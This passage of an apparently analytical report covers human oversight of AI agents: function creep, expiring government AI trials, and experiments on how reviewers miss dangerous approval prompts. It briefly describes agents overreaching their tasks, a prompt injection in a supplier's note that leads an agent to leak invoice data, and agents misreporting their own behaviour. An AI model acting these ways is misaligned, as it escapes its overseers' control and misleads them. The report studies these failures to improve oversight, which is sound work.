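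Reliance can also raise the expected harm, which the comparison leaves out. A mistake by the agent would now also affect the early payments and the month-end report. If each dependent process adds h to the expected harm per year, each new process strengthens the case for withdrawal when hT is larger than c. With T at three years and c at $4,000, that happens once h exceeds about $1,333. The manager can get a quote for the rebuilding work, but she can only estimate the extra harm until something goes wrong, so she may well give it too little weight.

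The six agencies' hypothetical procurement agent shows both effects. The organisation reviews its permissions only at deployment, and over time other agents come to rely on its outputs and implicitly trust its actions. When an attacker acts through it, the audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every step, which delays detection. An agent can therefore gain influence after its last review without receiving any new permissions, because the systems around it change.

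Reliance gives the company a reason to keep the finance agent, but not its administrator rights. If matching invoices, paying early and producing the report need only read access, the formula gives a value near zero for removing everything else, since n is zero for a permission that no process uses. But nobody has recorded which permissions the new processes need. A manager who can't tell which ones are needed has to treat them all as necessary, which lowers the withdrawal rate in the earlier growth model.

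### Function creep

The purpose of a trial can also change. The finance agent began by matching invoices and ended up influencing which suppliers get paid early. Scholars of surveillance and technology law call this function creep, the expansion of a system beyond its original purposes. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity".

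Each part of the definition applies to the finance agent. When the purchasing department starts paying suppliers based on the agent's matches, the change is transformative because the agent is now doing a different kind of work, whereas going from 100 matched invoices a week to 1,000 is more of the same work. The change is imperceptible because both steps feel to the people involved like using the agent a little more. It is contestable because the head of finance might have objected if someone had asked her. Koops argues that such a change looks linear but is non-linear, and that calling it "function creep" is a way to demand the debate that never took place. He also links it to ratchet effects, in which a change is easy to make and hard to reverse.

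An essay published by the AI Now Institute, a research group, argues that function creep is normal for algorithmic systems because they are built to take on new functions. This applies even more strongly to AI agents, which can start a new job as soon as someone types an instruction, provided their permissions cover it. A company that gives a general-purpose agent broad access should therefore expect people to find new uses for it, and can hardly call the result an accident. But expecting new uses in general is different from judging the ones that appear. The head of finance may know that agents acquire extra tasks and still never have considered whether the company's agent should affect payments.

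### What happened to documented trials

Trials often end without the system being adopted. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions dropped two AI projects that it had praised in its annual report. A-cubed was meant to help staff advise job seekers, and Aigent was meant to speed up disability payments. Việt Báo's *Anh tạm dừng triển khai các dự án AI*, a January 2025 Vietnamese news report on documents released under freedom-of-information law, attributes such failures to difficulty in making the systems scalable, reliable and thoroughly tested.

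According to the same report, the British government's AI incubator tested 57 ideas in a year and had 11 projects (19%) at various stages of trial. The figure doesn't show how many of the 11 became permanent, or whether anyone reviewed the access of any that did.

US figures are larger but no easier to turn into a rate. Federal agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025, excluding the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community, according to FedScoop. Roughly 9% had been retired, and most of the rest were still in pilots or earlier stages. A retired use may have been a failed pilot or a system that ran for years. Reporting has also changed. NASA reported 425 uses, up from 18, and attributed the increase to more comprehensive reporting. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* found that the number of agencies submitting uses rose from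 21 in 2023 to 41 in 2025.

#### The one-dollar deals

In August 2025, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the US government, announced that each agency could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 (GSA, 2025). The offer is the clearest case of a large trial with an end date. Google and Anthropic made similar offers for Gemini and Claude. Built In's *Why Are So Many Companies Selling AI Products to the U.S. Government* suggested that the companies might be using a trial period to avoid the usual obstacles to a purchase and become established in agencies.

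A year later, in August 2026, FedScoop reported that millions of federal employees had been using the three services under deals that would expire the following month, and that there was no public plan for what would come next. A GSA official said, however, that some vendors had agreed to extend limited-time offers. GSA then announced a 27-month agreement for ChatGPT, expected to start on 1 October 2026, under which agencies pay a discounted price for what they use.

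The ChatGPT trial led to a longer arrangement, but someone decided on it. The low price had an end date, which forced GSA to negotiate, much as an expiring credential would force a team to ask for renewal. Letting the service lapse was presumably harder because so many employees relied on it. GSA may equally have judged that it was worth the money, and the published terms don't show which reason mattered more. The deals mainly gave employees access to chat services, so they are better evidence about reliance than about agents' permissions.

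Agencies had little information for a careful comparison. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that the agencies it examined did not regularly collect lessons from buying AI, and officials told GAO that the costs were hard to understand. In FedScoop's *Federal AI is moving past the pilot phase*, two partners at the consultancy McKinsey say that few agencies can show what AI has changed in their services. McKinsey benefits if agencies see a problem, because it advises them on this, but its view fits what officials told GAO.

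Charging for use may reverse some of the expansion. GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, expects a "significant slowdown" in federal AI use as agencies move from trials to paid access, according to ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire*. A bill for each use makes it more expensive to keep the agent, and so makes withdrawing it more attractive. Access cost only $1 a year while people were forming habits.

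Governments can also withdraw access for reasons unrelated to cost. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reported that a clash between Anthropic and the Pentagon had led to a governmentwide ban on the company by March 2026. Yet when FedScoop described the expiring deals that August, it included Claude among the services federal employees had been using, so it is unclear how fully agencies carried out the ban.

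#### The missing conversion rate

None of these sources gives the share of AI trials that become permanent without a new decision, and no reliable estimate appears to exist. To measure it, researchers would have to follow a group of trials from the start and record which ended, which continued after a review, and which continued without one. The last group is the hardest to count because there is no decision on record. The documented trials are also mostly public projects that attracted attention, whereas a trial like the one in finance might never appear on any list.

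An organisation can stop a project and leave its accounts and tokens active, so a count of cancelled trials would not show how often access ends. SpyCloud was no longer a Drift customer when attackers used its token.

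## Why people stop scrutinising frequent approval requests

A company that has lost track of an agent's access can still require a person to approve its actions. If the support agent has kept an old permission to delete customer records, a manager who reads each request can refuse the deletion. But this protection depends on her reading the requests, and people tend to read them less carefully as they become more frequent. This happens for several reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Changing how a prompt looks may help someone who has stopped noticing it, but not someone who has decided that reading it is a waste of time.

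### Habituation to repeated warnings

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something they encounter repeatedly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) used brain scans to study people's responses to security warnings. Activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply when people saw a warning for the second time, and it kept falling with later viewings. The decline can therefore start long before anyone is tired or bored. In an earlier study, Anderson, Vance and colleagues found the same decline with images of ordinary software, though it was stronger for security warnings. They attribute the decline to how the brain works, not to laziness or carelessness.

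*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports a three-week experiment that tested whether people make worse decisions after seeing repeated warnings. Each weekday, 102 students used their own Android phones to download three apps from an online store and then ranked them. The students didn't know that the researchers ran the store. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record sound at any time or sell their browsing data, and the students had passed a quiz on these rules.

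For 55 of the students, the warning always looked the same. They rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start and 55% after three weeks. In the researchers' statistical model, each further warning lowered the odds of rejection by about 2.7%. Over the roughly 70 warnings each student saw, that cuts the odds to about a seventh of their starting value.

The students saw fewer than five warnings a day, and more than a third of the warnings concerned risky apps. Someone who supervises an agent may see many more prompts, nearly all of them harmless, so her attention could well decline faster. On the other hand, nothing bad happened to students who accepted a risky app. Some may have concluded from experience that the permissions were harmless in practice, and the experiment can't distinguish this from habituation.

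Vance and colleagues also scanned 15 people on five consecutive days and tracked their eyes as they looked at warnings. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline over the week. The average number of points on which their eyes rested fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth.

### Missing what is rare

A person can also look carefully and still miss a danger because it rarely appears, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated it in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* with simulated baggage screening, in which people looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. They missed the tool far more often when few images contained one. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets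 when at most one image in ten has one.

*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) gives the usual explanation that people who rarely find a target become more reluctant to say they see one and stop searching sooner. A manager who has approved hundreds of correct refunds would likewise need stronger evidence before refusing one, and would spend less time looking for it.

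The effect can be much larger for very rare targets. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, analysed millions of trials from a game in which players looked for illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

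These rates suggest that a safer agent could be harder to supervise. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, of which 100 are dangerous, and a reviewer catches 92% of the dangerous ones. She misses 8. If a better agent makes only 15 dangerous requests in 10,000, but she catches just 27% of them, she misses about 11. More dangerous requests get through, although the agent makes almost seven times fewer of them. These catch rates come from a game in which the rarest items may also have been harder to see, and reading a request differs from searching an image, so the example shows only that rarity can cancel a gain in safety.

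Mitroff points out that the rarity of each kind of target matters, as well as how rare targets are overall. About one mammogram in a hundred shows cancer, but any given sign of cancer can be ten times rarer. In the support example, one refund in 200 might have a mistake, usually a wrong amount, while one in 5,000 might go to an account that a fraudster has substituted. The manager could be good at catching wrong amounts and still miss the fraud.

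Knowing about the effect doesn't remove it. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, a researcher explains that people have surprisingly little voluntary control over how they search. Screening misses perhaps 20 to 30% of breast cancers, and the researcher's work suggests that around half of those misses may happen because the cancers are rare.

Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, helped people find more of the rare ones, and these also led to more false alarms. Other experiments suggest that some misses are hasty answers, because people corrected many of them when they had the chance. But letting people correct their last answer did not remove the effect of rarity when researchers used realistic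 X-ray images of luggage.

### Trusting a system that usually works

People who oversee a reliable machine may check it too little (automation complacency) or accept its suggestions when they are wrong (automation bias). Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and proposed a single explanation based on attention. Complacency appears when people are doing several tasks at once and the others compete with the automated one for their attention. The manager would therefore be more likely to check the refund requests too little if they arrived while she was on the phone with an angry customer than if she set aside half an hour for them.

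Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before they form their own. An approval prompt nearly always shows the decision first. If it proposes an $80 refund for a broken lamp, the manager starts from $80 and looks for a reason to object, whereas with only the customer's message she would have to work out for herself whether the company owes anything.

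Some of the manager's trust is reasonable, since 2,000 correct refund requests are evidence that the support agent is good at refunds. But if the agent later starts to propose changes to customer records, she may approve those out of the habit she formed with refunds, without any such evidence. Vance and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment in which people remembered their answers to earlier security warnings and repeated them for new ones, even when the level of risk had changed.

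### When ignoring prompts makes sense

Habituation, rarity and complacency all explain why people pay less attention than they would want to. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that ignoring security advice is often sensible, because the advice takes effort from everyone every day but benefits only the few people who would otherwise have become victims.

He gives the example of an attack that hits 1% of users a year, with each victim losing ten hours. The average loss is six minutes per user per year, or just under one second a day. Any precaution that takes longer than that each day takes more time than it saves, even if it works perfectly. He applies the same reasoning to the warnings that browsers show when they can't confirm a website's identity. As far as he could determine, every such warning that users saw was a false alarm. If so, reading them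 had no benefit.

Economists speak of rational inattention when people ignore information because it costs more to process than it is worth. For an approval prompt, let q be the share of requests that are dangerous, L the loss if one goes through, t the time it takes to read a request, and w the cost of the reader's time. If careful reading always catches the danger, it pays when

qL > wt

Suppose the manager needs one minute to check a request, her time costs $30 an hour, and one request in 1,000 is wrong. Each check costs 50 cents, so checking is worthwhile only if a mistake would cost more than $500. She can reasonably approve an $80 refund without checking it. But if the agent asks to deploy code that could cause a $50,000 outage, the expected loss is $50, which would justify well over an hour of her time. When both requests arrive in the same window with the same button, she may get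 used to clicking quickly on the many refunds and do the same for the rare deployment.

The manager also can't learn q reliably from experience. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, there is still a 37% chance that 1,000 in a row will be harmless. If she has never seen a bad request, she can't tell whether the danger is small or absent. When the possible loss is $50,000, that difference determines whether she should read the requests.

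Herley's argument is strongest when the person who reads the warning would also suffer the loss, because she can weigh the effort of reading against that loss. But he points out that banks cover most of what their customers lose to online fraud, which gives customers even less reason to heed warnings. An employee who approves an agent's actions is often in a similar position, since checking them takes her time but the company pays for mistakes. Approving without reading the prompt may then be rational for her but bad for the company.

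### How much depends on design

How often people ignore warnings depends partly on how the warnings are designed. In the phone experiment, the other 47 students got warnings that changed their appearance each time, some of them with animation. These students also started by rejecting 87% of the risky apps, but after three weeks they still rejected 76%, compared with 55% in the group whose warnings never changed. Akhawe and Felt (2013) similarly found that how often people clicked through web browser warnings varied greatly with the design.

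Not every redesign works. Vance and colleagues list a 2007 experiment in which people ignored a warning less often when its buttons moved around, but also a 2011 comparison of several browser warnings in which people mostly disregarded all of them. Even the changing phone warnings only slowed the decline. A new look addresses habituation, but there is little reason to expect it to help with rarity or with a prompt that isn't worth reading. To address those problems, a company would have to change which requests reach the person, and how many.

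### Why more prompts can let more danger through

A company that worries about its agent might ask a person to approve more of its actions. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simple model to show how this could backfire. Let l be the number of requests a reviewer has handled, including the current one, and C the number she can handle before she tires. The chance that she catches a dangerous request is

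r(l) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, l − C))

With C = 25, she catches every dangerous request among the first 25. Her chance of catching one then falls by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20% at the 65th, and it stays at 20% after that.

Now suppose that exactly one request in the stream is dangerous and that it is equally likely to be anywhere in it. Her chance of catching it is her average reliability over the whole stream. In a stream of 50, she averages 100% over the first 25 requests and 74% over the next 25, so her chance is 87%. In a stream of 100, she averages 100% over the first 25, 59% over the next 40 and 20% over the last 35, so her chance is about 56%.

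| Requests in the stream | Chance of catching the dangerous one |
|---|---|
| 25 | 100% |
| 50 | 87% |
| 100 | 56% |
| 500 | 27% |

Sending a reviewer more of an agent's actions to approve reduces the risk that a dangerous one runs without review, but increases the risk that she is too tired to notice it. If she sees only 25 of the agent's 500 actions, she reads them all well, but the dangerous one may be among the 475 she didn't see.

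To see how the two combine, suppose a filter ranks the 500 actions by apparent risk and sends her the riskiest ones. The filter is fairly good, so the dangerous action is probably near the top. The percentages in the second column below are made up, and those in the third come from Turan's formula.

| Actions sent to her | Chance the dangerous one is among them | Chance she catches it if it is | Chance it gets through |
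|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 100% | 40% |
| 25 | 80% | 100% | 20% |
| 50 | 90% | 87% | 22% |
| 100 | 95% | 56% | 47% |
| 500 | 100% | 27% | 73% |

The risk in the last column falls at first and then rises. Past about 25 actions, the filter adds mostly harmless ones. Each is unlikely to be the one that matters, but reviewing it tires her and makes her more likely to miss the one that does. She would be worse protection if the company sent her every action than if it sent her only ten.

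Turan finds the same pattern using 125 sample actions from a coding agent. Fixed rules and an AI model gave each action a risk score, and a simulated reviewer received every action that scored above a threshold. Turan varied the threshold and the reviewer's capacity.

| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Share of actions sent to the reviewer at the safest setting | Danger that gets through at that setting | Danger that gets through if the reviewer gets everything |
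|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Nobody measured this curve on people. Turan says it follows from the assumed fatigue function and claims only its shape, not the exact percentages. The sample also contains a much larger share of risky actions than an ordinary working day. By Turan's labels, 83 of the 125 actions needed a person's approval or should have been blocked, which helps explain why the safest setting still sends most of them to the reviewer. If nearly all actions were harmless, as in the made-up example, the best share to send for review could be far smaller.

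Unlike the simulated reviewer, real reviewers probably also make mistakes when fresh and recover at least partly between sessions. Their attention may depend on what the requests contain as well as how many there are. A reviewer might stay alert if ten of fifty requests were dangerous but not if all fifty were harmless, and the formula treats the two cases the same.

The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact formula. In the made-up example, sending all 500 actions to the reviewer would beat sending 25 only if she still caught more than 80% of the dangerous ones, on average, across all 500. The students whose warnings never changed fell well below that rate with fewer than five warnings a day. They were a different group doing a different task, so this isn't proof, but a company that sends every action to one person would need a reason to expect her to do better.

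### What is different about overseeing an agent

Most of the evidence so far comes from people who looked at warnings or images. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents make the job harder. Their position paper draws on other people's research and contains no new measurements.

The user of an agent is often also its overseer. A developer who asks a coding agent to fix a bug wants the bug fixed, but also has to judge whether each step is safe. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency when people had competing tasks like these. The developer also has a reason not to look too closely, because each refusal delays her own work. An airport screener doesn't have this reason, because searching a suitcase delays the passenger instead.

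An agent can also produce material faster than the manager can read it. To understand one request, she may need to know the agent's plan, its earlier steps, the tools it chose and the results it got. The approval prompt usually shows only the next step, which can look harmless alone. For example, record changes and refunds are risky together, but she would receive them as two separate requests, perhaps an hour apart, and could reasonably approve both.

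People therefore use shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts are sensible when the plan is accurate and the tests are thorough. But agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, and a developer would have to check the agent's actions to detect this.

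Judging a request takes skill, which may fade if the reviewer no longer does the work herself. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so she is less prepared to step in when it fails. A manager who used to settle refunds herself knows which complaints sound false and which products often break. After two years of approving the agent's proposals, she may no longer know, and a successor who has only approved proposals may never learn. A reviewer without this knowledge would be a weak check even if she were rested, attentive and had only five requests a day.

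Mitchell and colleagues cite several kinds of evidence for this loss of skill, but little of it comes from people who oversee agents for long periods. Some of it concerns older forms of automation, and some consists of developers' accounts of feeling detached from code they have to review. Mitchell and colleagues also cite, as initial evidence, brain recordings that showed weaker connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI model. The evidence makes the loss of skill plausible but doesn't show how fast it happens.

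People learned to judge the results of search engines, but they may not adapt as well to approval requests from agents. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks her to authorise an action in the middle of a long plan. They add that agents change too quickly for people to get used to them. The second argument seems weaker, since some habits, such as checking where money is going before approving a payment, would be useful with any agent. But people need feedback to adapt, and a manager who approves a wrong refund may never hear about it, whereas someone who relies on a bad search result usually finds out within seconds.

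## What studies of people approving AI agents' actions have found

In 2026, several researchers tested how people handle approval prompts from AI agents, adding to earlier evidence from browser warnings and baggage scans. The results vary widely. People stopped about 14% of dangerous commands in one experiment and about 60% of actions that went beyond the user's request in another. A manager who stops 60% of the support agent's bad requests still has a good deal of control over refunds, but if she stops only 14%, the agent has most of the authority in practice.

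### One dangerous command in a coding session

In the largest experiment, which Anthropic published in August 2026, the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

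Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

That decline fits the research on habituation, but it explains little of the overall failure, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Turan's simulated reviewer, who catches everything while fresh, is far more reliable than the testers were.

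The decline may also overstate the effect of time. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. Someone who clicks without reading gets through 50 prompts sooner than someone who reads each one, so the testers who saw the command late may have been less careful from the start.

Anthropic used the result to promote its own automated reviewer. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake, and some may have reasoned that a test environment contained nothing worth protecting. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?*, and 82% said they were more likely to grant a permission request in a controlled or isolated environment. About 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. The testers might have refused more often on their employer's systems.

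Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused ordinary prompts. If they refused 3% of those, as users do in practice, some of the 143 refusals may have had nothing to do with danger.

### Supervising an agent for a simulated day

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. They supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant took or proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond the tasks, such as buying a lounge pass.

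One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action. They approved 94% of the required actions and 40% of the overreaching actions, so they could tell the two apart fairly well.

A second group of 35 people first set standing rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. For each kind, they chose whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first, or never do it. After statistical adjustment, this group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the first group (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), even though they could think about their rules before any requests arrived.

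Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. They approved 133 of the 199 overreach requests they were asked about. The rules automatically allowed only 15 other overreach actions.

| Overreach action | Approved by people who saw every action | Approved by rule-writers when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
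| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |

Part of the difference between the columns comes from who received each prompt. Someone who chose "never" for private information got no prompt about reading messages, so the second column leaves out some of the most cautious people. This can't explain the whole result, because 60% of all overreach actions, including those that the rules allowed or blocked automatically, went ahead in the second group, compared with 40% in the first.

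Haste doesn't seem to be the reason either, since the rule-writers took about nine seconds per prompt, compared with about eight in the first group. Perhaps writing a rule made them feel they had already set a limit, but Yan did not ask for their reasons.

Some people approved actions they had earlier said they would never want. Before the simulated day, Yan asked all participants how an assistant should handle similar situations. The rule-writers later received 56 prompts asking them to approve overreach that they had said should never happen, and they approved 24. They may have reconsidered, since paying $25 for a lounge can look reasonable on the day of a flight. Even so, an "ask" rule gave them little protection against changing their minds when the assistant made a specific proposal.

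The 40% figure for the first group can include approvals that were not mistakes, because people can want something they did not request. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport, for example, which seems harmless. Excluding that action, the first group approved 32% of the overreach.

The assistant was also simulated, so nobody could lose money or data. Yan added people to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, to bring it closer in size to the others. Among the randomly assigned participants, the difference was larger, at 25 points, but only 16 of them had written rules.

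### Why the two results differ so much

People in Yan's study who saw every action stopped more than four times the share of unwanted actions that Anthropic's testers stopped, but the two experiments differed in many ways.

| | Anthropic's testers | Yan's first group |
|---|---|---|
| Main job | coding | supervising the assistant |
| Unwanted actions | one swapped prompt | 7 of 18 |
| Length of session | over 50 prompts for some | 18 prompts |
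| Content of the prompt | a command | a description in everyday words |
| Unwanted actions stopped | 13.6% | 59.7% |

The lack of real stakes can't account for the gap by itself, because neither group had anything to lose.

#### Session length

Session length explains very little of the 46-point gap between the two groups. Counting only the commands that Anthropic's testers saw early raises their rate from 13.6% to about 17%, which narrows the gap by roughly 3 points.

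#### The share of dangerous actions

The rarity of actions that should be rejected could matter much more, as rarity did in the visual search game described earlier. A tester who had approved dozens of ordinary commands had little reason to expect a dangerous one, whereas more than a third of the actions in Yan's study were overreach. But neither study varied the share of such actions while keeping everything else the same.

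Yan's study compared its first group with a third group of 44 people, but this gives only weak evidence because the third group saw a much higher share of overreach. For this group, a model let eight required actions run automatically and sent the other ten, seven of which were overreach, to the participant.

| Group | Share of prompts that were overreach | Share of those prompts approved |
|---|---|---|
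| Saw every action | 39% | 40% |
| Wrote rules first | 52% | 67% |
| Saw what the model passed on | 70% | 46% |

People were no stricter in the groups where overreach was more common. But the groups also differed in other ways, and because overreach was common in all three, the comparison can't show what happens when it is rare.

People may have become more careful after the first overreach. In both versions of the simulated day, this was the call to the airport, which only 12% of the first group refused. That is close to the 13.6% refusal rate among Anthropic's testers, who saw a single dangerous prompt. The next overreach was the travel insurance, which 65% refused. But the phone call was also the mildest of the seven overreaches, so its low refusal rate may have nothing to do with coming first. An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying which overreach people see first.

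#### The wording of the prompt

A third experiment varied what the approval prompt said while keeping the share of bad actions fixed. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 unpaid volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them about malicious actions. In one example, a user wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

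Twenty people used each of four versions of the prompt:

| Information in the prompt | Malicious actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
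| The same facts, organised around the consequence of the action | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Giving people better information cut their approval of malicious actions by more than half. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Organising the same facts around the consequence may have helped further, but that difference could be due to chance. Hossain and colleagues call their analysis exploratory and did not register it in advance.

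The wording could therefore explain a good part of the gap between the two larger experiments. Yan's participants read descriptions such as "Read your private messages", which take no technical knowledge to judge, while Anthropic's testers had to recognise the danger in a command.

But wording probably doesn't explain all of it. Anthropic describes its commands as clearly dangerous, so the testers had the relevant fact on the screen, whereas many of Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did not. Yet even with the shortest prompt, the volunteers stopped 45% of the malicious actions, over three times the testers' rate. Half the actions they saw were malicious, and they had no other work to do.

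This suggests that rarity and competing work are important causes, and that wording also plays a part. The ranking is tentative because the three experiments used different people, tasks and definitions of a bad action. A better test would give the same kind of developers the same dangerous commands during real coding work, and vary how often the commands appeared and how the prompts described them.

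### What a high approval rate shows

Experiments can measure how often people miss dangerous requests because the researchers know which requests are dangerous. Records from actual use usually contain only whether people approved each request. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of individual permission prompts in Claude Code. It argues that such a high rate suggests many people click without reading, but acknowledges that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

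If dangerous requests are rare, careful and careless reviewers would have almost the same approval rate. Suppose a careful reviewer refuses 95% of dangerous requests and 3% of harmless ones, perhaps because she wants the work done differently, while a careless reviewer refuses 3% of both.

| Share of requests that are dangerous | Careful reviewer approves | Careless reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
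| 1 in 1,000 | 96.9% | 97% |
| 1 in 100 | 96.1% | 97% |
| 1 in 10 | 87.8% | 97% |

When one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who catches nearly every dangerous request and one who catches almost none have approval rates that differ by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The approval rate becomes informative only when dangerous requests are common.

In Yan's study, the people who saw every action approved about 73% of them. If only one action in 1,000 had been overreach, and they had approved overreach and other actions at the same rates as before, they would have approved about 94% overall. That rate alone might make them look careless, even though they would still have stopped 60% of the overreach.

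Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an earlier approval rate of 93% for Claude Code, so the share of refusals fell from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, the model may have proposed fewer bad commands, or the mix of users may have changed. Saved allow-rules would tend to raise the share of refusals, since they remove many routine prompts from the count.

In Anthropic's usage data, users reject only 3% of prompts to approve individual actions, but 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. The company concludes that people examine plans more closely.

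That may be true, but other explanations also fit the numbers. A user may reject a plan because of any one of its steps. If users had a 3% chance of objecting to each step, independently of the others, they would reject a 16-step plan about 39% of the time, since 1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39. Rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for a different approach, and little work is lost because the agent hasn't started.

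Some people do catch mistakes. To test its automated reviewer, Anthropic collected 52 cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, including some from sessions in which an employee had refused the action. The company wrote that switching to the automated reviewer is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. The 97% rate doesn't show how many users are that careful. The experiment with the swapped command, despite its limits, is much better evidence of inattention because Anthropic knew what each tester should have refused.

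### What developers say they read

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. These figures add up to slightly more than 100%, perhaps because some people do different things at different times. About a third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is probably higher.

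The survey suggests that many developers give some requests more attention than others. Some 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests.

Rationing attention works only if dangerous requests look different from harmless ones. Sending a file to an approved auditor doesn't look like deletion or a request for more privileges, so a developer who watches for those could easily approve it. One interviewee described approving an action and then watching the agent do something they hadn't expected.

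Self-reports are weak evidence of what people do. Nearly half of the survey respondents said they read carefully, while only one in seven of Anthropic's testers stopped a dangerous command. The two groups are different, so this doesn't prove the respondents exaggerated. The survey researchers also recruited partly through their own contacts and through online communities about software and AI agents, which may have attracted people especially interested in the subject.

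### From approving each step to stepping in

Many people turn off approval prompts for whole sessions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code use up to early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with around 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working. People with around 10 sessions interrupted it in about 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops, and the median is about 45 seconds.

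Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which the company takes as a sign that they are actively monitoring it. On this reading, a person could stop approving steps and still have effective control.

The same figures are also consistent with users becoming less careful. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without stepping in. When an agent never stops for approval, someone who used to correct it by refusing a prompt has to interrupt it mid-turn instead, so interruptions could rise even if that person watched less closely than before.

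Users' reasons for interrupting Claude give limited support to the idea that they are watching for danger. Anthropic had Claude classify a large sample of interruptions. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other common reasons were that the user had enough help, wanted to take the next step personally, or had changed the requirements. Preventing harm was not among the common reasons listed, although some of the corrections may have prevented it.

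The figures also don't necessarily show individual people changing. The study included only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time it appeared in February must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred to work without approval prompts from the beginning. Some people may also have taken a while to change Claude Code's default setting, which required approval at the time.

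Choosing between the two readings requires knowing how often experienced users stop a harmful action before it finishes. A count of interruptions doesn't show this, because it leaves out the harmful actions that nobody interrupted.

### What reports of damage add

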